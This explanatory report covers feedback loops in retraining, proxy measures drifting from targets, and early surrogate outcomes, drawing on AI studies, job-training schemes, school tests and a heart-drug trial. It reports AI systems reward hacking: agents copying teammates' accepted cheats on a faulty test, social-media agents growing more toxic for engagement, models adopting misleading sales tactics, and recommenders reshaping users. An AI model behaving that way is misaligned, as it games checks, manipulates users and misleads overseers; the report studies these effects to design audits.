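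With a coefficient of 1, the warmth rises by 1 every month and never settles. With 1.2, the monthly values are 1, 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and the steps keep growing. The fit still looks perfect each month. Feedback can also be negative, as when a traffic app recommends a clear road and so many drivers take it that it jams. A coefficient of −1 makes the sequence alternate between 1 and 0.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β. Here ε is the most the data can shift per unit of change in the model, and β is the limit on how fast the slope of the loss can change. The curvature γ is how sharply the loss rises away from the best fit. If the loss is nearly flat, a small shift in the data can move the best fit a long way. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. For squared error γ equals β, so the limit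 on ε is 1, as in the example.

They also simulated a bank that keeps retraining a credit score, using data on 18,357 people who could alter three of their ten characteristics, such as the number of open credit lines. The model settled within a few rounds when people responded weakly, but not when they responded strongly. With weak responses, it also settled when it was adjusted only slightly each round, even though none of the settings met the paper's condition for this. A system that fails such a condition may therefore still settle.

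### Why a stable point need not be a good one

At a stable point, retraining a model on the data that results from its use returns the same model. Another model might still have a lower loss once people have reacted to it. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, a model predicts a yes-or-no outcome for two groups. Suppose that without any model, the outcome would be yes for 70% of the first group and 30% of the second. The model predicts 0.5 + θ for the first group and 0.5 − θ for the second, and its predictions raise the first group's true rate by 0.2θ and lower the second's by the same amount.

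Retraining settles at θ = 0.25, where the predictions of 75% and 25% are exactly right. But the average squared error is lowest at θ = 0.33 (0.183 instead of 0.188), where the model exaggerates the difference between the groups. The exaggeration makes people within each group more alike and so easier to predict, which means the model gains accuracy by changing them. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the point where retraining settles and the point with the lowest error are close together when the model's influence is weak, but neither point depends on whether people are better off.

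Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic about strong feedback. In Hardt's model, the data combine a stable signal s, such as an item's real quality, with an echo of the model's last prediction, of strength b. With a penalty δ on large predictions, retraining gives

$$f_{t+1} = \frac{s + b f_t}{1+\delta}$$

which settles whenever b is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. A feedback strength of 1.2 would make predictions grow forever without a penalty, but with δ = 0.5 they settle at s/(1.5 − 1.2), or 3.3 times the signal. The predictions are too large but rank items correctly. Hardt suggests that even if clicks depend 90% on a platform's display ranking and 10% on quality, repeated optimisation will eventually rank items by quality.

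The ranking is reliable only if feedback is equally strong for every item. Suppose useful replies have a signal of 1 and a feedback strength of 0.2, while flattering replies have a signal of 0.8 and a feedback strength of 0.5, because people quickly get used to flattery. Without a penalty, Hardt's formula for unequal feedback gives useful replies a value of 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 and flattering replies a value of 0.8/(1 − 0.5) = 1.6, so the flattering replies rank higher. A stable signal can also reflect something that users liked from the start but that does them no good.

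The makers can use Hardt's model to measure the feedback by dividing the change in one round by the change in the previous round, then multiplying by 1 + δ. In the warmth example, the changes are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so the ratio is 0.5. Two retrainings are enough to measure it, even if the process would never settle. The ratio is misleading if tastes also drift for other reasons, such as a rival product, or if the feedback itself changes between rounds.

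### Populations that react gradually

People often take more than one round to adjust. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (2021) gives the example of loan applicants, who need time to open new credit lines after a bank changes its criteria. To account for this delay, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the new data depend on both the previous data and the current model.

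In the assistant's case, users might like a warmth of 1 + εd + εθ, where θ is the assistant's current warmth and d is the warmth they liked a month earlier. The makers always set θ equal to d, so each version's warmth is 1 plus 2ε times the last version's, and retraining settles only if ε is below 0.5. With ε = 0.6, the warmth goes 1, 2.2, 3.64 and keeps growing, whereas it would settle at 2.5 if users' preferences didn't depend on d.

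A short test would be falsely reassuring here. If the makers increase the assistant's warmth by one unit and ask users a month later, the users' ideal will have risen by 0.6, below the limit of 1. If the makers hold that version fixed and keep asking, the rise grows to 0.96, then 1.18, and eventually approaches 1.5.

Groups can also react at different speeds. In another of Brown and colleagues' examples, one group responds to the current version of the institution's model, the next group to the version before, and so on, so the data keep shifting for a while after the institution stops changing the model. The institution could retrain immediately or wait for the data to settle before each retraining, and Brown and colleagues prove that both approaches converge under similar conditions. Retraining immediately has the faster general guarantee, but waiting can require fewer retrainings. Waiting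 would also let the assistant's makers see the full response to one version before they release another.

### When selection rewards a system for changing its users

A news recommender can predict clicks more accurately by modelling its users better or by making them more predictable. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested which training methods lead a system to make its users more predictable.

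In their simplest test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly 0 next time. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, a program that always predicts 0 has an average total squared error of 2, while one that always predicts slightly more than 0.5 for the first number and 0 for the second has an error of about 1.25.

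Ordinary training, which reduces only the current error, almost never led learners to make their own future task easier. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the behaviour became common even though the scoring had not changed, because learners that made their future task easier got better scores and the method copied them.

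The assistant's developers do something similar if they try several versions for a month each and build on the one with the best ratings. Even if training scores every reply separately, the monthly choice can favour a version because it changed its users in ways that raised its ratings.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which reading about a topic increased interest in it, and users who liked the top story came back more often. They ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders each. Population-based training raised accuracy sooner, but it also changed the mix of users and their interests faster, and changed those interests more overall. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. The extra shift appeared only when accuracy was above 60%, so tests on weaker recommenders would have missed it. The researchers built the shifts into the simulation,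 so the experiment can't show how common they are in real services.

As a remedy, they rotated learners among separate copies of the environment, so that a learner rarely benefited from its own changes. This mostly worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

### Feedback without retraining

A language model can respond to feedback even if nobody retrains it, because its earlier outputs and their results can become part of the text it reads. In 2024, Alexander Pan and colleagues described one harmful result, which they called in-context reward hacking. In one of their simulations, an agent wrote social media posts, saw which ones drew more engagement, and used those to write the next ones. Over many cycles, the posts became more engaging and more toxic. A test on a fixed list of prompts would have missed this, because the agent would never have seen how its posts performed.

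Later work trained models directly on such feedback. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports that models trained to sell products to simulated customers also became better at selling to real people. The paper warns that models can adopt misleading or emotionally charged strategies because these raise approval or engagement. It also found that model providers had strict safeguards for election content but no comparable ones for optimising sales or engagement.

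### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents that work in teams also read one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether agents copy cheating. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade code written just to pass that test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. In the team experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' submissions, which usually showed whether an automatic check had accepted them.

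Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Its agents cheated at very different rates depending on what they saw:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task, working alone | 7% |
| A record containing only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

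These rates come from several experiments, but Vaid also compared conditions within each one. The same cheat spread much more when the record labelled it as accepted, so agents seem to treat the label as permission. Many agents also copied rejected cheats, perhaps because the record showed them a method that worked.

Testing one agent at a time would have suggested that this model rarely cheats, and could also have ranked models wrongly. With no accepted cheat in the record, gpt-4.1 cheated less often than gpt-5.6-terra (9% against 17%), but after a single accepted cheat it cheated more often (86% against 58%). Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. However, Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so a developer's next model may behave differently.

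A tester can sometimes find the problem without running a whole team of agents. Many of Vaid's experiments gave an agent a prepared record containing a cheat from an earlier run. But 30 of 68 single agents cheated even with an empty record, after reading one sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted.

The effect partly carried over to new work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% went on to cheat on a second problem with an empty record in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared (39% against 32%).

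Vaid also placed a cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others, though this is weaker evidence than the planted records because cheating neighbours were not randomly assigned. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so how much cheating spreads depends heavily on the task. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test.

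Warnings worked best when they came early. After an honest agent sent a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule, the cheating rate was 20% if the shared record had no labels, but 82% if the record already showed the cheat as accepted. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. Keeping rejected cheats out of the shared record may also help, though nobody has tested this yet.

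### Checks to run

Before a release, developers can simulate several months of use and retraining. They don't know how strongly real users will react, so they should test a range of feedback strengths, include delayed reactions, and find the strength at which the assistant's behaviour no longer stabilises. If agents share work, some runs should include a cheat by another agent that was accepted. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, recommend judging whole sequences of interactions, since each step can look harmless alone.

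The makers also need a measurement from before the first cycle. *Evolving Deception* (2026) reports deception rates above 0.84 in AI bidding agents that had not yet adapted through repeated interaction, so a high rate after many cycles would not by itself show that the cycles caused it. Simulated users react only in the ways their designers thought of, so a simulation can reveal a problem but can't rule one out.

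After a release, the makers can compare people who have used the assistant with people who haven't. They show both groups the same replies from an old version and a new one, without saying which is which. With invented approval rates, the result might be:

| Replies from | New users | Users of six months or more |
|---|---|---|
| January's version | 70% | 60% |
| June's version | 71% | 80% |

New users see almost no improvement from January's version to June's, while long-standing users strongly prefer June's and like January's less than newcomers do. Either the assistant has changed long-standing users' tastes, or people with other tastes have left. To tell which, the makers can ask people to rate a few fixed replies when they join and again six months later, and check whether those who left had rated them differently at the start. A randomised holdout would give stronger evidence. The makers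 could also give a warmer version to randomly chosen users and measure how much more warmth they come to like, which estimates the feedback coefficient directly. They should keep measuring until the estimate stops rising.

Finally, the makers should track who uses the assistant and what they ask, as well as the score. Suppose casual users approve of 80% of replies and experts approve of 60%. If the two groups are equally large, overall approval is 70%. If experts leave until they make up only a fifth of users, approval rises to 76% although nobody likes the assistant any better. Weighting the two groups equally again brings the figure back to 70%. Krueger and colleagues measured such changes by the KL divergence between the current and original mix of users, which is about 0.19 nats in this example. They also measured how far the interests of each type of user had moved from their starting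 point. Reweighting doesn't correct for changes in the tastes of the users who remain, so the makers need both measures.

If the assistant also trains on text that earlier versions wrote, its makers should track the share of fresh human text. In Hardt's idealised model, if each round uses 10% fresh text and 90% text from the latest version, 28% of the original gap between the assistant's text and human text remains after twelve rounds. If the makers instead add each round's mixture to a pool that keeps all earlier text, and the starting pool is as large as one batch, about 80% remains. With no fresh text, the gap never closes. Results can be worse in real training, because rare kinds of text may disappear when models repeatedly learn from their own output.

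## Testing whether the measure has come apart from the target

After the assistant's makers allow for changes in who uses it and what those users like, they still need to know whether highly rated replies leave people better off three months later, as they did before training rewarded ratings. They can measure how closely the reward model's scores match the results of the three-month calls and compare this with an earlier measurement.

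### Comparing the link before and after a reward

Outsiders seldom see how people game a measure. Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues (2011), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, point out that much of the evidence comes from schemes whose rules make one trick easy to recognise, such as moving a bad result into another financial year. Courty and Marschke (2008), in *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures*, proposed a test that doesn't require knowing the trick. They estimate how strongly the proxy and the target are associated before and after the proxy is rewarded, and interpret a fall as distortion, because people who find ways to raise the proxy alone add variation to it that is unrelated to the target.

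In *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures*, Sloof and van Praag (2014) explain that the association between the proxy and the target can be either their correlation or the slope from a regression of the target on the proxy. The slope is the average difference in the target between cases one proxy point apart. If incentives overall haven't weakened, a fall in the covariance is evidence that people are doing things that harm the target.

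An example with invented numbers shows what each statistic detects. Suppose the benefit produced varies across job centres with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy equals that benefit plus noise with the same standard deviation. Once centres earn a bonus based on the proxy, they inflate it. If they inflate it by different amounts, those amounts have a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated to the benefit each centre produces.

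| What the centres do | Correlation | Slope | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inflation (before the bonus) | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Inflate by different amounts, at no cost to trainees | 0.58 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| Inflate by different amounts, losing half a point of benefit per point | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| All inflate by the same amount | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1.0 |

In the last row every figure is too high, yet all three statistics are the same as before the bonus. This is a serious gap when testing AI systems, because training can make every reply a little more flattering at once. The makers should therefore also compare averages. If the mean score has risen by a point and the mean result of the calls hasn't changed, a high correlation doesn't show that the rise in scores is real.

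Courty and Marschke applied their test to the American job-training programme's switch to rewarding centres for trainees' employment and earnings in the three months after a case closed. They found evidence consistent with distortion, but Sloof and van Praag call it weak support. One possible reason is that the new measures resembled the ones they replaced, so centres may not have changed their behaviour much. The test also needs data on the target, which can be expensive to collect. Courty and Marschke cite an estimate of over $21 million for a seven-year experiment that measured the programme's effects at only 16 of its roughly 620 centres.

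Recalculating a measure under a stricter rule can show more clearly whether it has drifted from its target. Courty and Marschke estimated how much lower employment rates would have been if centres couldn't choose when to close a case. Some of the difference reflected real jobs, since people did find work in the weeks after training, but the centres' choice of date decided which weeks counted. Heckman and colleagues also report that trainees had smaller earnings gains if they received training in June, when the financial year was ending and staff were busy managing the figures. This suggests that managing the figures harmed trainees as well as flattering the statistics.

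### A profit measure that lost its link to shareholder returns

Sloof and van Praag applied the test to companies that began to pay their boards on Economic Value Added, a trademarked version of residual income. Residual income is operating profit after tax minus a charge for the capital a company uses. At the 10% charge the researchers used, a company with a profit of $150 million and capital of $1 billion has a residual income of $50 million. The proxy was the yearly change in residual income, which they calculated from published accounts without the trademarked adjustments. The target was the company's shareholder return relative to that of other companies.

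The companies had chosen the measure themselves, mostly in the mid-1990s, which creates a problem. A board is more likely to adopt a measure that has recently tracked shareholder returns well, and if that was partly luck, the correlation will fall afterwards even if nobody games anything. The researchers therefore compared the adopters with two sets of companies that didn't use such a measure, over eight years before and eight years after adoption:

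| Comparison | Adopters, before → after | Others, before → after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 pairs, same industry and similar size | 0.30 → 0.07 | 0.01 → 0.10 | −0.32 |
| 31 pairs, same earlier correlation | 0.23 → 0.01 | 0.24 → 0.17 | −0.16 |

Matching companies on their earlier correlation halves the estimate, so luck seems to explain a good part of the fall. The remaining difference is statistically significant over eight years (p = 0.03), but over ten years it shrinks to −0.09 and is no longer significant (p = 0.14).

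The evidence of gaming is weaker. Among the adopters, the covariance roughly halved in the first set of pairs and fell below zero in the second, but most of these falls could easily be due to chance. The difference between the groups is large mainly because the covariance at least doubled among the other companies. Sloof and van Praag also caution that Economic Value Added may still be less distorted than the alternatives.

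The assistant's makers could make the same mistake as the boards if they chose ratings as a reward because a pilot survey happened to show that ratings correlated highly with later benefit. They need to measure the baseline correlation in a fresh sample, collected after they choose the proxy and before they train on it.

### When selection lowers the correlation

A correlation can also fall because the data cover a narrower range. Suppose scores and later benefit correlate at r = 0.70 across all the replies the assistant might give. The makers then start filtering replies by score, which halves the standard deviation of the scores. If the relationship is linear and the scatter around the line is the same everywhere, the new correlation is

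$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

where u is the new standard deviation of the scores divided by the old one. With u = 0.5, the correlation drops to 0.44 with no gaming at all. The covariance drops by three-quarters, which could pass for evidence of harm. The slope doesn't change, because a reply that scores one point higher is still better by the same amount on average.

The slope is therefore the better statistic when the makers have selected on the score, but it is less reliable when the candidates have become more alike. In the earlier example of a measure that wears out, the standard deviation of true quality fell from 2 points to 0.5 while the noise stayed at 1. The slope of quality on score then falls from 0.80 to 0.20, again without gaming. In this case the makers can instead regress score on quality, which gives a slope of 1 both times if the audit measures quality accurately.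 Unlike the correlation, the slope also changes if a new reward model uses a different scale.

Developers of AI systems can avoid much of this trouble because they can save old versions and run them again. They can give the January and June versions to randomly chosen users in the same weeks, switch off any filtering, and score both with the same reward model. If the scores and outcomes have similar spreads for both versions, the correlations between score and outcome are comparable. Otherwise, developers should report the spreads and slopes too.

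### Auditing one school test with another

When nobody collected a baseline, an audit measure can still help if it covers the same period as the rewarded one. In the 1990s, Texas counted state test scores towards graduation and the evaluation of teachers and principals. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared these scores with results from a national test that had no consequences for schools or pupils. The state published its questions after each test and wrote similar ones the next year, so schools could drill pupils on the old questions. The national test spread a much larger pool of questions across pupils, and outside staff supervised it.

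Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores in Texas rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the ethnic group. On the national test, they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, and most of that increase was in line with the national trend. In maths, Texas fourth graders gained 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations on the national test over four years, well above the national trend, but they gained even more on the state test.

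Smaller gains on the national audit test don't prove that the state scores were inflated, since the two tests cover somewhat different skills. The opposite trends in the gap between black and white pupils are harder to explain. The gap was large and grew slightly on the national test, while on the state test it shrank until it was about half as big. Klein and colleagues suggest that schools with many poor and minority pupils may have spent more time on drills, but they didn't test this.

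They also gave three independent tests to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools. The state maths test correlated with the independent maths test at 0.46 among individual pupils, but at only 0.02 among school averages. Averaging usually strengthens such correlations because it removes noise, and the three independent tests correlated with one another at 0.71 to 0.88 among schools. A narrower range of scores doesn't explain the drop, because school averages varied about as much on both maths tests, relative to the spread among pupils. With 20 schools, the true correlation could plausibly be as high as 0.46, and the schools weren't a representative sample. Still, the state rewarded schools on their results, and school-level scores carried little information about maths. If the assistant's makers use ratings to choose versions, they should likewise test the correlation among whole versions,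 because a good correlation among single replies may not carry over.

The choice of comparison matters even when everyone accepts the audit measure. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes how another RAND team had recently praised Texas's gains on the same national test. That team compared states after adjusting for pupils' backgrounds, while Klein and colleagues asked whether the state's own scores could be trusted.

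Heckman and colleagues summarise a 2005 study by Brian Jacob, which found that maths and reading achievement rose sharply after Chicago began to hold schools accountable for test results in 1996–97. Teachers also put more pupils into special education, held more of them back a year, and spent less time on science and social studies, where less was at stake. An audit should therefore cover the neglected subjects as well as maths and reading, and check whether pupils have been moved between groups, which can change an average without anyone learning more.

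An audit measure may need its own comparison group, even if it seems close to the real goal. Job-training officials later tried comparing trainees' earnings before and after the programme, but earnings typically dip just before people enrol, so they would have recovered somewhat without training. Similarly, people who ask the assistant about a problem may be better off three months later whatever it told them.

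### Tracking the link during training

Developers can continuously calculate the association between the proxy and the true reward if they record the true reward but never train on it. Sahoo and Shenk (2026) did this in *Better Call Reward* while training Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on yes-or-no legal questions. The proxy rewarded citations, legal jargon and length. The true reward was +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer.

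On 320 test questions, the model's accuracy fell from 50%, which is chance, to 7%. The share of replies that gave an answer in the required form fell from 90% to 11%. Many answers may have been cut off, because replies were limited to 256 tokens (short pieces of text), the proxy kept rewarding length beyond that limit, and the instructions put the answer last. Testing the trained model again with a higher limit would show whether it had also learned to avoid giving an answer, but the researchers left that for later work.

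Sahoo and Shenk tracked two statistics. One was the correlation between proxy and true reward over a moving window. The other, which they call the regret gap, compares how far each has risen since the start:

$$G_t = (P_t - P_0) - \alpha\,(T_t - T_0)$$

Here P and T are smoothed averages of the proxy and the true reward, and α converts true reward into proxy points. They estimated α from the first tenth of training, assuming the proxy and the true reward still moved together then. The gap rose to around 2 at times and ended at 1.1. The correlation stayed near zero throughout and ended at −0.02, so the before-and-after test had no fall to detect. The proxy was barely related to correctness from the start, and checking it on a few hundred replies before training would have exposed the problem.

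The gap statistic also had a poor baseline, because accuracy on a smaller set of 84 questions had already dropped from 50% to 33% by step 45 of 476, within the period assumed to be healthy. Estimating α from replies the model wrote before training is safer.

Most of the collapse did not show in the true reward, because guessing and silence both earn zero on average. From the published rates, the average true reward on the 320 questions fell only from about 0.10 before training to about 0.03 after it, while accuracy fell by 43 points. Reporting the shares of correct, wrong and missing answers separately would have made the failure obvious.

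A further diagnostic failed because it used the same features as the proxy. Sahoo and Shenk designed a score for how lawyerly a reply looked, but it depended almost entirely on length. As replies grew to the length limit, nearly all of them got the top score, whether right or wrong. A check on the form of citations also failed. It passed all 12 case names it found in one set of replies, including *Boxx v. Long*, which appeared five times and which the researchers suspect is a memorised pattern. Finding out which cases exist would require searching a case database.

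To be useful, a rolling correlation should match the comparisons that training makes. The method in this experiment generates eight replies to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so the correlation should measure whether higher-scoring replies to the same question are better. A correlation pooled across questions can be high merely because easy questions get high scores and good outcomes whatever the model writes.

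### When averages agree but the top scores don't

Optimisation favours the highest-scoring replies, which barely affect an average. Suppose the score equals the true value for 999 replies in 1,000, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. The remaining reply is worth 0 but scores 10 because of an error in the reward model. The average score is then 5.005, the average value is 4.995, and the correlation between score and value is 0.95, so both the averages and the correlation make the score look like an excellent proxy.

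Now suppose the assistant writes several replies and sends the one with the highest score. With 100 replies to choose from, users get a worthless one about 10% of the time. With 1,000, they get one 63% of the time. There is a 61% chance that a random audit of 500 replies would contain no worthless ones and so give no warning.

The makers should therefore sort replies into bands by score and audit a sample from each, with far more from the top band than its share of all replies. To estimate the overall average, they can weight each band's result by its true share. They should also audit the replies the assistant picks when it chooses among more candidates than it does now, since those resemble what further optimisation will produce.

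### How an audit measure wears out

An audit measure loses its independence once the makers use it to choose what to release. Suppose they have 100 candidate versions that are equally good, and they phone 400 users of each. If outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, each version's average has a standard error of 0.05. Through luck alone, the highest of the 100 averages is expected to be about 2.5 standard errors, or 0.125, above the true value. The expected gap is 1.5 standard errors with 10 candidates and 3.2 with 1,000.

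Combining changes that each seemed to help can overstate improvement more than picking the single best one. Suppose the makers try 100 useless changes on one fixed set of expert-graded questions, keep the 50 or so that seem to help, and combine them. If the errors are independent and the effects add up, the combined version will appear about 5.6 standard errors better than the original on those questions, but it will be no better on new ones.

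The simplest protection is for the makers to choose a version with one set of calls and estimate its benefit with a fresh set that played no part in the choice. If fresh data are expensive, they can limit how often developers consult the audit and how much they learn each time, for instance by revealing only whether a version beat the old one by a margin fixed in advance.

The reusable holdout, a method that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2015, lets developers test many more changes on the same data. They explore one sample freely but can query a second, guarded sample only through a program. For each change, the program compares the effect in the two samples. If the results are close, it returns the figure from the open sample, which reveals almost nothing about the guarded one. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the guarded figure with some random noise and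 counts the query towards a fixed limit. Say the threshold is 0.04. If a change gains 0.10 in the open sample and 0.09 in the guarded one, the program returns 0.10. If a change gains 0.12 and 0.01, it returns roughly 0.01, and the developers learn that they had fitted noise. Once they reach the limit, they need new data.

These methods protect against chance patterns, but people can also manipulate an audit. *Goodhart's Law*, a report on measures in defence analysis by Stumborg, Blasius and colleagues, recommends using data that the measured organisation didn't generate, collecting it after the activity is over, and varying the measures at random. For the assistant, a separate team could run the calls and keep the product team from knowing which chats are in the sample.

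### A procedure for the test

1. Collect a baseline before training on the proxy, using a different sample from the one that led to its choice. If it's too late for that, use the oldest saved version.
2. Give the old and new versions to randomly chosen users in the same weeks, without filtering replies by score. Detecting a fall in correlation from 0.5 to 0.4 four times out of five takes about 1,000 completed calls per version.
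3. Score both versions with the same reward model, and ask the same questions in every call.
4. For each version, calculate the averages and standard deviations of score and outcome, the correlation, and the slope of outcome on score.
5. Repeat the comparison within score bands, with extra calls for the highest band, and for important groups of users.
6. Compare the pattern with the table below.
7. Confirm any surprising result on a sample that nobody has used. Keep a record of every time someone consults the audit, and allow for repeated testing if the check runs every month.

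| Pattern in the new version | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Correlation lower, slope the same, scores less spread out | A narrower range of scores |
| Scores higher, outcomes no better, correlation and slope the same | Inflation of all replies by a similar amount |
| Correlation and slope lower, outcomes no worse | Uneven inflation, or candidates that have become more alike |
| Correlation and slope lower, outcomes worse | Optimisation that harms users |
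| Overall figures the same, outcomes worse in the highest score band | Errors that further optimisation will exploit |

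## Choosing early indicators of late outcomes

Even a perfect audit measure can arrive too late, as the three-month calls do for the assistant's monthly releases. The makers can also ask users after a week whether their problem is settled, and use the answers to predict the results of the calls. An early outcome used in place of a late one is called a surrogate. A surrogate is also a proxy, so the makers need to know when they can trust it.

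### When an early outcome can replace a late one

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for surrogates in 1989. As Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, state it, the treatment W (here, the version a user gets) must be independent of the late outcome Y once we know the surrogate S and the user's background X:

$$W \perp Y \mid S, X$$

An early result can serve as a surrogate for a late outcome only if, among similar users with the same early result, those on the new version do as well later as those on the old one. This requires the version to affect the late outcome only through the surrogate.

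A surrogate can predict the late outcome well and still fail this criterion, as some invented figures show:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Users who say after a week that their problem is settled | 50% | 70% |
| Better off at three months, among those who said so | 80% | 65% |
| Better off at three months, among the rest | 40% | 25% |
| Better off at three months, all users | 60% | 53% |

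With either version, users who say their problem is settled are 40 percentage points more likely to be better off later than users who don't. The new version raises the share who say so from 50% to 70%. From the old version's figures, the makers would expect 68% of users to be better off (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 40%), but the share falls from 60% to 53%. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a surrogate associated with better outcomes but makes the outcome worse.

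Here the new version does harm by a route that bypasses the surrogate. But *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that a surrogate can fail even when it carries the treatment's whole effect, if something else influences both the early and the late outcome. Suppose the surrogate is whether users come back within a week. Half of the users are well organised, and 80% of them come back, compared with 20% of the others. Organised users who don't come back have a 70% chance of a good outcome, and the others who don't come back have a 30% chance. Coming back wastes time and lowers anyone's chance by 5 percentage points. Users who come back still do better than those who don't (57% against 38%), because most of them are organised. If the makers send reminders that bring everyone back, the overall share with a good outcome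 falls from 47.5% to 45%, although the makers might have expected it to rise to 57%.

### Drugs that steadied the heart and raised deaths

Among people who have survived a heart attack, those with extra beats from the heart's lower chambers are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors therefore hoped that drugs which suppress these beats would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this on patients with at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), the researchers first tried up to three drugs on each of 2,309 patients, and found one that suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them. They then randomly gave each of these patients either the drug that had worked or a placebo. The comparison therefore included only people in whom the drug was known to improve the surrogate.

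In 1989 the researchers stopped using two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because 56 of the 730 patients taking them had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The final figures for these two drugs, from HRS's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a summary on the website of a society of heart-rhythm specialists, cover an average of ten months:

| Deaths | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
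|---|---|---|
| From irregular heartbeats | 43 | 16 |
| From other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| From other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

Non-fatal problems such as fainting, heart failure and further heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, so adding them as early indicators wouldn't have revealed the danger. The final analysis couldn't explain the extra deaths. The trial is strong evidence against these two drugs for this kind of patient, but *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have overextended the result to heart conditions outside the trial's scope.

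The extra beats predicted death among untreated patients, but doctors needed to know whether a drug's effect on the beats would predict its effect on deaths. Fleming and DeMets set this requirement for any surrogate in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*.

### Predicting outcomes is different from predicting effects

The American job-training programme, whose centres learned to game each new measure, used early results as a proxy for trainees' long-term gains. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011), in *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, checked these results against an experiment at 16 centres. It randomly gave accepted applicants access to the programme or excluded them for 18 months, and surveys followed their earnings for up to 30 months.

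Nobody can observe what a particular trainee would have earned without training. Heckman and colleagues therefore formed 43 overlapping groups, defined by characteristics such as education, race and recent employment. For each group, they calculated the average early result and the programme's effect on later earnings, and then estimated how the effect changed with the early result. The table gives the change in the earnings effect, with standard errors in brackets:

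| Difference in the early result | Women, 18 months | Women, 30 months | Men, 18 months | Men, 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 more per hour on leaving | −$578 (304) | −$1,730 (1,281) | $465 (395) | −$1,406 (1,653) |
| 10 points more in work on leaving | −$12 (94) | −$207 (393) | $254 (138) | $367 (587) |
| $1 more per week, 13 weeks later | −$4 (9) | −$12 (37) | $7 (7) | −$21 (32) |
| 10 points more in work, 13 weeks later | $151 (148) | −$187 (624) | $258 (249) | $1,872 (984) |

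Useful early measures would have produced clearly positive figures throughout, but only men's employment showed some promise. Heckman and colleagues also looked at effects on later employment, and across all 32 estimates no early measure explained more than 13% of the differences between groups. Waiting 13 weeks before measuring usually made the prediction worse.

The standard errors are too large for the negative figures to prove that the measures pointed the wrong way. Noise in the estimated effects also lowers the share that any measure could explain. But four of the six earlier studies that Heckman and colleagues review reached similar conclusions. The most favourable study covered a programme that trained fairly similar people for a single occupation, home health aide. Early indicators may work better when the treatment and the people vary less.

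A measure that predicts outcomes well can still be a poor guide to a programme's effect, because some people would do well without the programme. Suppose 80% of recently employed trainees have a job after a training programme, and 78% would have had one without it. Among long-term unemployed trainees, the shares are 40% and 25%. The recently employed are twice as likely to have a job afterwards, but training raises their employment rate by only 2 percentage points, compared with 15 for the long-term unemployed. For the same reason, a high correlation between users' early and late results doesn't show that a product version that improves the early result will also improve the late one.

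### Combining several early outcomes

A single early outcome rarely captures every way in which a treatment works. Athey and colleagues combine several into a surrogate index, which is a prediction of the late outcome from early ones. The method needs two sets of data: past records that contain both early and late outcomes, and a new experiment that contains only early ones. The assistant's makers would follow three steps:

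1. Using past users, fit a model that predicts the late outcome from the early outcomes and the users' background.
2. Apply the model to everyone in the new experiment, which gives each user a predicted late outcome.
3. Subtract the average prediction for users on the old version from the average for users on the new one.

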